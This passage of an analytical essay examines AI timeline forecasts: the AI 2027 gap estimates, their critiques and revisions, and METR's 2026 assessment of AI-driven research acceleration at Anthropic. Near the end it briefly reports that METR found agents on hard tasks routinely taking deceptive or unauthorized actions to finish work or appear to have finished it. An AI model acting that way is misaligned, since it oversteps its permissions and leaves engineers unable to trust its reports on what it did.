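The gap has since narrowed quickly. Nine months after the release of Opus 4.6, the best score was 41.3%, still a little short of half. Someone who assumed in February that the software horizon applied to freelance work would have been at least nine months too early, and perhaps about a year if scores keep rising. An error of that size matters much more to a forecaster who expects a milestone in two years than to one who expects it in twenty.

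The comparison is rough, because the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on freelance projects that had taken people longer. The models couldn't transcribe music, which a professional can do quickly, but they made some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. So a longer time horizon doesn't mean that AI can do any particular longer project.

Some of the rise also came from better working arrangements. By summer 2026 the evaluators were giving models more professional software, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI that criticised the work until it approved the result or the money ran out. The critic helped because the models tended to overrate their own work. This supports Newman's point that noticing mistakes is a separate skill, but it shows that developers can supply a missing skill fairly easily once they have identified it.

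The score can't keep multiplying because it can't exceed 100%, so the odds of success are a better measure. The best system's odds rose 27-fold in just over a year, from about one success for every 39 failures to seven successes for every ten failures. Another increase of that size would bring the score to 95% in late 2027. If each of the last few projects fails for its own reason, they could take much longer, as the rarest driving problems did.

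*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a much wider gap inside AI companies. It estimates from the METR trend that the leading models should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September, 133 times the roughly 12 minutes implied by OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. An 80% threshold is a harsh test for real work, though, because if more than a fifth of the tasks people give an AI are impossible or badly described, its success rate will never reach 80%, however capable it is.

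The Remote Labor Index can't confirm or refute Newman's larger claim. Its developers left out projects that require dealing with other people, and every brief contained enough information to finish the job, so a person had already decided what the client needed. They also left out back-end programming, which their judges couldn't easily evaluate and at which AI is probably better than average. A typical project takes a day or two, which is short enough for a person to keep the whole job in their head.

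## The AI 2027 list of gaps

Forecasters have also tried to estimate how long AI would need to get from passing tasks to finishing projects. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) started from an AI that does well on clean research tasks and estimated how many months it would take until AI could do all the programming at an AI company. Their forecast accompanied the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025. Eli Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario. Nikola Jurkovic was at Harvard and worked part-time for METR. The forecasting company FutureSearch supplied its own numbers. The forecasters published their list of gaps, estimates and code, so critics could examine each part.

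The end point is a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any coding task that an AI company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The company must be able to run 30 copies for each of its research engineers on 5% of its computing power, with each copy working 30 times as fast as the best engineer. People could still decide which experiments to run.

The forecast begins with RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, such as fine-tuning a small language model. A score of 0 means no improvement on METR's starting code, and a score of 1 matches an expert's solution. The median person scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight, and the best AI in early 2025 scored about 0.6. The forecasters counted RE-Bench as *saturated* at 1.5, roughly what they thought the best people could achieve. Lifland and FutureSearch gave an 80% interval of September 2025 to January 2031 for when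 AI would reach that score. Jurkovic's interval was only August 2025 to November 2026.

### Seven gaps and their sizes

An AI that saturates RE-Bench would still be unable to do much of a programmer's work, so the forecasters listed seven remaining gaps. The table gives their median estimates for these gaps, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

| Gap | What the AI must also be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
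|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Software tasks that take a person weeks, with clear instructions and automatic tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Large changes to code of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several projects that depend on one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialization | The exact projects of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
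| Cost and speed | All of this 30 times faster, with 30 times as many copies as engineers | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | Anything else a superhuman coder needs | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The row for other gaps, which the forecasters included for "unknown unknowns", makes up 13% of Lifland's total, 9% of Jurkovic's and 20% of FutureSearch's.

The forecasters defined each gap by a milestone that includes all the earlier ones, so each estimate covers only the work that remains after the previous milestone. They estimated a month or two for working on parallel projects because an AI that can change huge programs without tests would already have most of the necessary skills. This avoids counting the same work twice, but the later estimates depend on skills carrying over from one kind of work to the next.

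The largest of Lifland's gaps is based on the trend in time horizons. He expected an AI that saturates RE-Bench to have an 80% time horizon of about 2.7 hours, and put the first milestone at about 89 hours, the middle of a range from eight hours to 1,000. Going from 2.7 hours to 89 takes about five doublings, or 15 months at three months each. The simulation, which also lets the doublings speed up or slow down, gives a median of 18 months.

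The estimate for feedback loops depends more on judgment. Lifland guessed that removing RE-Bench's automatic scoring would add 1–18 months. He multiplied this by 2–10, because RE-Bench without scoring would still be much easier to evaluate than the vaguest real work. He then multiplied by 10–50%, because an AI that had closed the earlier gaps would have learned much of this already. He used a language model, o3-mini, to combine the three ranges into 0.8–45 months, which he accepted as roughly right. Jurkovic started with 12–24 months and expected earlier progress to cover about half, leaving 6–12 months. He entered a median of 3 months, partly because he thought training on tasks that are easy to check might carry over to other work.

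The row for other gaps has the least support. Neither Lifland nor Jurkovic gives a reason for his number, and the text under FutureSearch's estimate repeats its explanation of the feedback gap word for word. A forecaster can't itemize unknown work but can compare the allowance for it with what earlier projects needed. Lifland adds 15% to his total for the named gaps, Jurkovic adds 10% and FutureSearch adds 25%. The pioneer plants RAND studied would have needed an allowance of a little over 100% at the research stage. At that rate, Lifland's allowance would have been about 37 months instead of 5.5, although the extra work would take less calendar time if AI had sped up research by then.

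### Why the model doesn't add medians

The sums in the table are only a rough guide, because the model treats each gap as a range of possible lengths. Most of the ranges follow a *lognormal* distribution, in which very long values are more likely than under a bell curve. Its median is the geometric mean of the two ends of the 80% interval, and its mean is

mean = median × exp(σ²/2), where σ = ln(upper end / lower end) / 2.56.

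Lifland's median for the feedback gap is √(0.8 × 45), or 6 months. Since σ is 1.57, the mean is 6 × 3.44, or about 21 months. He gave even odds that the gap would take less than 6 months and a 10% chance that it would take more than 45 months, which is longer than his seven medians combined.

The model draws a length for every gap, adds them, and repeats this thousands of times. The lengths are drawn with a correlation of 0.7, because if one gap is harder than expected, the others probably are too. Lifland's medians for the six gaps after the time horizon add up to 24.5 months, while the means add up to about 68. With the correlation, the median of the total is about 30 months. The difference matters most for late dates, and Lifland's model gave more than a one-in-ten chance that the superhuman coder would arrive after 2050.

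The model then turns months of 2024 progress into calendar time. Lifland expected a superhuman coder to make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast. He counted algorithms and computation as half of AI progress each, so AI progress would run 4.75 times as fast as in 2024, or (8.5 + 1) / 2. The pace rises toward that figure as the AI closes the gaps.

Adding Lifland's 42.5 months to his median date for saturating RE-Bench gives a date in 2030, but his model's median was December 2028. Jurkovic's median was 2027 and FutureSearch's was 2032. All three then adjusted for factors outside the model, such as economic conditions, which moved their medians to 2030, 2028 and 2033 respectively.

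### A physicist checks the code

The most detailed criticism came from a pseudonymous computational physicist, titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. The forecasters had fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores, assuming that scores would eventually level off around 2.0. The curve predicted saturation in 2026, but a fit without that assumption implied that RE-Bench was already close to its ceiling. More importantly, the simulation used dates that Lifland and Jurkovic had entered themselves instead of the curve, and Jurkovic's most likely date was earlier than the curve's whole 80% interval.

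titotal also objected to the assumption that time horizons might grow faster than exponentially. In one version, which Lifland gave a 45% chance and Jurkovic 40%, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, then n doublings take

T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months.

This never exceeds 10T, no matter how large n is. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds.

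This is a serious problem for the forecasters' simpler method, which extends the time-horizon trend until it reaches a very long required horizon. It matters much less for the list of gaps, where the trend covers only about five doublings. If the first doubling takes three months, all five take 12.3 months under the accelerating curve and 15 under a steady one. The critic acknowledged that the choice of curve had little effect on this method.

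titotal argued that the remaining gaps are guesses about a technology that doesn't exist yet, and that there is no good way to validate them. The estimate for engineering complexity is also inconsistent with the rest of the model. Lifland assumed that time horizons would still be doubling every three months at that stage, but the accelerating curve would already have cut the doubling time to little more than one month. Correcting that would shorten the gap. So the critique gives reasons to distrust the estimates, but it doesn't show that the list was too short.

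The speed-up from AI-assisted research affects the forecast more than most of the rows do. titotal found that removing it moves the median from Lifland's list about four years later. The model's formula also implied that AI had sped up research since 2022 by much more than Jurkovic believed.

Lifland answered for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the AI 2027 forecasters. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that a graph they had circulated didn't represent the model, that the write-up should have explained how they chose the RE-Bench dates, and that the model might be better without RE-Bench, which was partly left over from a version they had built before METR published its time horizons. They disagreed that a forecast should leave out factors nobody has measured, since these include some of the most important ones. Lifland conceded that the number of parameters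 he had set by judgment was a reason to distrust the result, but he still thought the model was the least bad one available.

I think both sides were partly right. Leaving out the feedback gap because nobody has data on it would mean estimating it at zero. But an estimate made by multiplying three guesses mainly reflects the forecaster's beliefs, and putting it in a simulation can make it look better supported than it is.

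### FutureSearch's dissent and the planning fallacy

FutureSearch's medians add up to 32 months more than Lifland's, although both used the same seven rows. The feedback gap accounts for 12 months of the difference, unknown gaps for 9, engineering complexity for 8, and cost and speed for 7. Smaller gaps add about one more month, but FutureSearch's estimate for the time-horizon gap is five months shorter than Lifland's. Most of the disagreement was therefore about how large the listed gaps are. On feedback, FutureSearch pointed out that AI agents checked their RE-Bench scores 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked theirs 3.4 times. Real projects have no score that can be checked that often, and they involve dozens of people whose wishes change.

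FutureSearch's *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (2025) predicted that even if the scenario's developments happened as described, they would come much later. Real experiments can take weeks or months, and programmers need to know a lot about their organization and coworkers. FutureSearch also doubted that a leading company would devote most of its resources to AI for its own use, since OpenAI was then talking more about consumer revenue. It added that a government might intervene. The last two objections fall outside the seven gaps, and Lifland and Jurkovic's model assumed no government slowdown.

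The planning fallacy might also make the estimates too low. One of the AI 2027 forecasters conceded this to Steve Newman, to the extent that their method resembled planning, and wanted to think more about how closely it did.

Lifland based his estimates for the time horizon, engineering complexity, and cost and speed mostly on measured trends, and they account for 27.9 of his 42.5 months. He estimated the other 14.6 by imagining what an AI would still have to learn, which is much closer to how students predict when they will finish a thesis. If those parts took twice as long as he expected, the total would rise by about a third, to 57.1 months. If the trends also failed to carry over to real work, the whole total would need correcting.

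### How the dates moved

Lifland revised the model in May 2025, and the median from the list of gaps moved from December 2028 to March 2030. The largest change, worth eight months, allowed for software improvements becoming harder to find. Slower growth in research staff added four months, and slower growth in computation added two. Lifland did not change the estimates for the named gaps or the unknown ones.

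In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model. According to its *AI Futures Model* (2025), the new version put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one did. *AI Futures Model* attributes the five-year change, measured from the old method of extending time horizons, to these causes.

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it automates coding | 2 years |
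| Slower growth in computation and research staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computation as well as people | 1 year |
| New estimates for other inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |

About 0.6 years of the revision came from new evidence that 80% time horizons were growing more slowly than expected. Better modeling accounted for more. The forecasters found no eighth gap, but they had overestimated how quickly AI would help close the seven on their list, because their model left out the computation that experiments need and assumed that improvements would never get harder to find. These errors had the same effect as leaving gaps off the list, but asking what skills an AI coder lacks would not have revealed them.

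The new model also dropped the list. Its forecasters extrapolate the time horizon to the length they think an *Automated Coder* needs, so that one number now has to account for every difference between METR's tasks and real work. The Automated Coder is a somewhat easier milestone than the superhuman coder, reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. Kokotajlo initially set the required time horizon at three years and Lifland at about 125 years, a figure he confirmed in the AI Futures Project's replies to readers. Going from 3 years to 125 takes 5.4 doublings, or about two and a half years at the 5.5 months per doubling that both assumed. That is roughly the gap between their forecast dates at the time, though other inputs differed too.

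| Date of forecast | Milestone | Lifland's median | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder, all factors considered | 2030 | not given in the forecast |
| Early 2026 | Automated Coder | early 2032 | late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2030 | mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2030 | November 2027 |

The forecast dates moved earlier again in April 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Lifland cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5, and Kokotajlo cut his to 4. Kokotajlo also lowered the required time horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

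In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) introduced a method that they preferred to time horizons. It uses *labour uplift*, the factor by which AI multiplies engineers' output. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift for programmers at leading companies was already 2, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings. At five months per doubling, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. Combining several methods moved his overall median to November 2027.

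Uplift has one clear advantage over a list of gaps, because a good measurement of it includes the effect of problems nobody has named. If AI can write a program but can't tell what the client wants, the programmer saves less time. But the existing measurements are poor. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In an Anthropic survey, employees' answers averaged 4. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is a judgment that falls between these figures.

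Lifland has repeatedly added time for unknown problems. In April 2025, partly by instinct, he moved his median from the model's December 2028 to 2030, in addition to the 5.5 months in the list. He later wrote that he was glad he had, because 2030 looked more accurate. In August 2026 he kept a smaller allowance, since the forecasters had tested the new model more thoroughly. Nobody can yet say whether the original allowance was the right size, because Lifland judged it against his later forecasts, not the arrival of a superhuman coder.

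METR built an alternative model with fewer assumptions. Its *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a median of late 2032 for automating more than 99% of AI research and development. That milestone requires more than automated coding, so the forecast doesn't contradict Lifland's.

### Was the scenario too fast?

Some press reports made the revisions look larger than they were by comparing the scenario's 2027 with medians from the new model, as *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely single year, and their medians were already later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the forecasters tried to depict what they thought most likely, and that it is debatable whether this meant the median or the mode.

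Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, reached 74.5% by mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model that matched the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in a faulty graph the forecasters had published. Labour uplift was further behind, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of its starting level.

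A preliminary update in July raised the figure to about 75%, and the August forecast gave a range of 70–90%. Part of the difference from February arose because by August they had dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores that AI had missed. They also graded their own predictions, though they published the individual results.

At 65% of the predicted pace, an interval in the scenario takes 1.5 times as long as predicted, and at 90% it takes 1.1 times as long. Both corrections are smaller than the doubling that research-stage estimates for RAND's plants would have needed, and they apply to the scenario, which was faster than its authors' median forecasts. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, progress at 75% of the scenario's pace would bring the Automated Coder in mid-2027, which is earlier than any of the authors' current medians. The results so far suggest that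 the scenario was too optimistic, but not that the median forecasts were.

### Which gaps closed faster or slower

Epoch AI reports that the best RE-Bench score by December 2025 was 1.13 on five of the seven tasks, below the saturation mark of 1.5. The median forecast in a public survey had been 1.1. Kokotajlo had expected faster progress, and his RE-Bench forecast was among his worst, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

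Scores rose sharply soon afterward. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* reports how often each model passed the tasks, based on METR's records. Claude Opus 4.5 passed on 62% of its attempts, and Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, passed on 97%. The pass mark is the average human score, well below the forecasters' 1.5, so these results don't prove saturation, but they suggest it was close in early 2026. That is near the middle of Jurkovic's interval and earlier than Lifland's median.

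The evidence on the time-horizon gap is mixed. METR estimated that the best public models in May 2026 had an 80% time horizon of about an hour and a half. Reaching 89 hours would take nearly six more doublings, or about two years at four months each, compared with the 16–18 months that Lifland and Jurkovic listed. But their milestone covers only software projects with clear instructions and tests, and AI has advanced especially fast on those. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that AI agents complete projects that would take an expert days or weeks when progress is easy to check, such as reproducing an existing program. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts a 50% time horizon of years to decades on such tasks by the end of 2026.

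I think the gap is closing faster than the list implied for work that an AI can check as it goes, and more slowly for other work. The milestone falls between the two because it requires 80% reliability on a wide variety of projects. METR's usual tests contain too few long tasks to settle the question.

There is less evidence about engineering complexity. AI agents have written a web browser and a C compiler from scratch, but the milestone requires changing a codebase of half a million lines that other people wrote. This is harder in a different way, because the agent has to work out why the existing code was written as it was.

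The feedback gap seems to be taking longer to close than Lifland and Jurkovic expected. METR found agents much weaker at strategic judgment than at work they could easily check. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index give a rough measure of the delay. On these, AI reached the completion rate implied by its software time horizon at least 9 months late, while Lifland's median forecast for the gap was 6 months and Jurkovic's was 3. FutureSearch's forecast of 18.3 months could still prove closest. The comparison is loose because most of the projects were not programming, and they came with detailed briefs, which would make them easier than the milestone in one respect.

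Nobody has published a direct test of the next three gaps. But METR found that AI agents were doing significant engineering work inside AI companies, which is consistent with the small estimate for specialization. Nobody can fairly test cost and speed until an AI can do the whole job at any price.

The list may also be missing an item, since none of its seven rows covers making the AI honest about its own work. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or unauthorized actions to finish the work or to appear to have finished it. An engineer who can't trust an AI's report has to check the code, which takes much of the time the AI was supposed to save. Brendan Halstead, one of the August forecasters, thinks AI's judgment and alignment could become the bottleneck for the Automated Coder, although the present uplift already includes the harm that flaws in them have done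 so far.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo named two other gaps, learning continuously on the job and learning from fewer examples, but he wasn't sure that automating AI research required either ability. Nobody has estimated how many months these problems would add. The 5.5 months in Lifland's list had to cover all of them.

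## Whether AI-driven research makes up for missing items

A forecast that leaves out some of the remaining work doesn't always give a date that is too early. If AI speeds up research more than the forecaster assumed, developers may finish both the listed and the missing work in the time allowed for the listed work alone. This depends on how much work the list leaves out and how large the extra speedup is.

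### How much acceleration cancels missing work

Suppose a forecaster lists work that would take L months at today's pace, and hidden subproblems add a share h to it. If research speeds up by a constant factor a, the whole job takes

T = L × (1 + h) / a.

The original date holds when a = 1 + h, where a is the speedup and h is hidden work as a fraction of listed work. The gaps on Lifland's list for AI 2027 would take 42.5 months to close at the 2024 pace. If hidden work adds 50%, the total rises to 63.75 months at that pace, or 37.5 months at 1.7 times the pace, which is five months less than the original 42.5. If hidden work adds 100%, roughly the amount by which research-stage estimates fell short for the pioneer plants that RAND studied, the work takes 50 months at the same speedup.

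This example treats the list as a forecast that included no acceleration, but Lifland had already assumed that AI would speed up research. Only acceleration beyond what the forecaster assumed can make up for hidden work. If she assumed a factor a₀, the forecast date still holds when a / a₀ = 1 + h. For example, if she assumed 1.3 and the actual factor is 1.7, research goes 1.31 times as fast as she expected, which makes up for hidden work equal to 31% of the list.

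Omitted work delays a milestone less when progress accelerates, even if the forecaster has already assumed that acceleration. Suppose the pace starts at the 2024 rate and doubles every year. Lifland's 42.5 months of work then take 21.5 months, and adding 50% more work raises that to 26.7. The added work would have taken 21 months at the 2024 pace, but it delays the milestone by only about five, because by then developers are working more than three times as fast.

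The calculation so far assumes that AI speeds up hidden work as much as listed work, but automated gene sequencing suggests it may not. The new machines put the Human Genome Project back on schedule but did little for the repetitive stretches of DNA. If hidden work continues at the old pace, the job takes L/a + hL months and finishes on the original date only when h = 1 − 1/a.

| Speed-up beyond what the forecast assumed | Hidden work it cancels if all work speeds up | Hidden work it cancels if only listed work speeds up |
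|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10% | 9% |
| 1.4 | 40% | 29% |
| 1.7 | 70% | 41% |
| 1.9 | 90% | 47% |
| 2.9 | 190% | 66% |

The last column never reaches 100%. If the work missing from the list is as large as the work on it, and AI doesn't help with the missing work, the forecast will be too early no matter how quickly AI finishes everything else.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, Anthropic let METR study its internal research to find out whether Anthropic's AI models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and records of AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR saw test scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor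 received access to those models.

METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. The index combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results.

| Basis for the estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
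|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

By the main estimate, Anthropic's models improved as much in one year as they previously had in two. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' ability, which would make the later growth look too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the figure for Anthropic alone is probably the better guide.

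Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably contributed to its start in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times the earlier rate and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI alone would raise the pace to 1 + (0.8 × 0.9), or about 1.7 times the earlier rate. If the pace is 1.4 times the earlier rate, the same share gives about 1.3 times.

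Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it said which findings depended on the missing material.

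METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa writes that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its own early-warning threshold by July.

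How much missing work a speed-up of 1.7 times would offset depends on the speed-up a forecast already assumed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. For a forecast built on those figures, a speed-up of 1.7 times would offset missing items worth about 30–50% of the listed work, for as long as it lasts. A speed-up of 1.3 times would offset at most about 15%, and possibly nothing.

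### How much research AI companies have automated

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish their own measurements of how much research AI does. These figures each cover one part of the process, so they are easier to interpret than the overall pace but less directly useful to a forecaster.

When researchers gave OpenAI's agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% in October, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that results varied widely with the kind of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models.

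Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an estimate of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude leads under human supervision, based on ratings by the company's own models. The share was 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks in May, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier.

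The amount of code is a poorer guide. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day as in earlier years, but the company's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. An engineer with a fast assistant may write code that she wouldn't otherwise have thought worth the effort. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argued in one of METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase in code still implies that researchers get more than twice as much done.

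OpenAI made a similar distinction in September, when it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI's earlier post, *Research acceleration* (2026), cautions that research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't keep up with these measures. People still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

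### Cotra's estimate of a tenfold labour uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra (2026), who took no part in METR's assessment, estimated how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

The growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency add up (as logarithms) to the growth rate of effective compute. Researchers mainly improve the algorithms. Call the growth rate from training compute c and the growth rate from algorithms s. If total growth doubles while c stays the same, the new growth rate from algorithms has to be

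2(c + s) − c = 2s + c.

Algorithms now have to improve 2 + c/s times as fast as before. That is three times as fast if both inputs contributed equally before, and 2.5 times as fast if algorithms contributed twice as much as training compute. Cotra puts the factor at 2.5–3 but uses 2–3, because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that their own work and the compute for experiments matter equally, which economists express as a Cobb–Douglas function:

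rate of discovery = labour^½ × experiment compute^½.

If compute for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to be multiplied by the square of the desired speed-up. A 2–3x speed-up in algorithmic progress therefore requires 4–9 times as much labour.

Cotra's last adjustment is for diminishing returns. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, and each later one takes more work. The number of human researchers is growing no faster than it used to, so AI has to provide a growing uplift to keep the pace at twice the old rate. She guesses that after several months at that pace the uplift is around 10, though it could be substantially higher or lower.

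An uplift of 10 means that researchers accomplish as much as if they could think, read, type and hold meetings ten times as fast. This is a larger gain than giving each researcher nine assistants, since a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done as one person. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published in April, Greenblatt applied the same test to an earlier claim and thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was yielding even a fourfold gain.

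Anthropic's staff now informally report an uplift of about 12, close to Cotra's figure. This supports her estimate somewhat, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey about AI use provided little evidence because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them.

The result also depends heavily on how much labour matters compared with compute. Cotra gives labour an exponent of ½, whereas a forecasting model METR published in February gave it 12–35% of the combined weight. Suppose algorithms are improving 2.5 times as fast, experiment compute hasn't accelerated, and the weights on labour and compute add up to one.

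| Weight on labour | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 |
| 0.35 | 14 |
| 0.12 | about 2,000 |

AI is very unlikely to have made researchers 2,000 times as productive. So if METR's estimate of the acceleration is right, either labour matters more than the low end of that range implies, or something other than AI labour caused much of the speed-up.

### The AI Futures Project revises its dates

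The METR assessment contradicted the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts, which were less than three months old. The project's three main forecasters had each run its model with their own assumptions. Even Daniel Kokotajlo's version, which had the fastest progress, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this speedup put Anthropic five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, although many of the scenario's other predictions had come true late.

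Kokotajlo previously gave even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. He and the others now expect it in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. They based the new dates on several simple methods as well as the old model.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
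| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic automates | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Use Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving itself | some time in 2027, if better software alone can keep progress accelerating |
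| Keep only the old model's simulations that show 1.7 times acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

None of these methods lists the abilities that AI still lacks. Most extrapolate a measured quantity, so a hidden subproblem changes the forecast date only if it changes the trend. The methods also draw on much of the same evidence from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

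The earliest date, February 2027, comes from the weakest method, which discards every simulation that doesn't match METR's estimate of 1.7 for the acceleration. At most 4% of the simulations remain in Kokotajlo's version, and they reached 1.7 through combinations of assumptions that the forecasters had thought unlikely. The real acceleration may have had other causes. When the forecasters also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May, the forecast dates moved later, because the acceleration had grown more slowly since May than in most of the remaining simulations.

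The forecasters considered several explanations for their model's error, including wrong settings and a wrong structure, but reached no strong conclusion. One of the main causes they suspect involves coding by AI that has nearly reached the Automated Coder milestone. Their calculations also imply that recent gains on the capabilities index have added more to the labour uplift per point than earlier gains did.

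This partly reverses the forecasters' largest change of December 2025, when they reduced the speed-up they expected before AI automated coding. The METR assessment suggests they reduced it too far.

Others also moved their dates earlier, though not always as far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also reports that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Patel had previously expected that in 2030 he would be identifying further missing pieces.

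### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that making one part of a computation faster helps only as much as the other parts allow. If AI does a share f of the work, and does it s times as fast as people did, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If AI automates a fraction f of the work, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to 1 / (1 − f), even if AI does its share instantly. Automating 90% of the work therefore gives at most ten times the speed. Newman called the AI 2027 scenario a bet against this law because its dates depend on large speed-ups from AI that can do most but not all of the work.

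In its February model, METR assumed that AI had automated 25–50% of the work by January 2026, which implies an uplift of 1.33 to 2. An uplift of 10 would require automating 90% of the work. If the only automated work were the 26% that Claude led at Anthropic in August, the uplift would be at most 1.35. The difference between these figures and Cotra's estimate needs explaining.

One explanation is that AI saves time on work that it doesn't lead, for example by writing most of the code for an experiment that a person designed. Researchers may also do more of whatever has become easy, such as running ten quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Davidson's 2023 model allows for this kind of switching, but its ceiling for 26% is still only about 2.5. The remaining possibility is that the uplift is much smaller than 10 and METR overestimated either the acceleration or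 AI's share of it.

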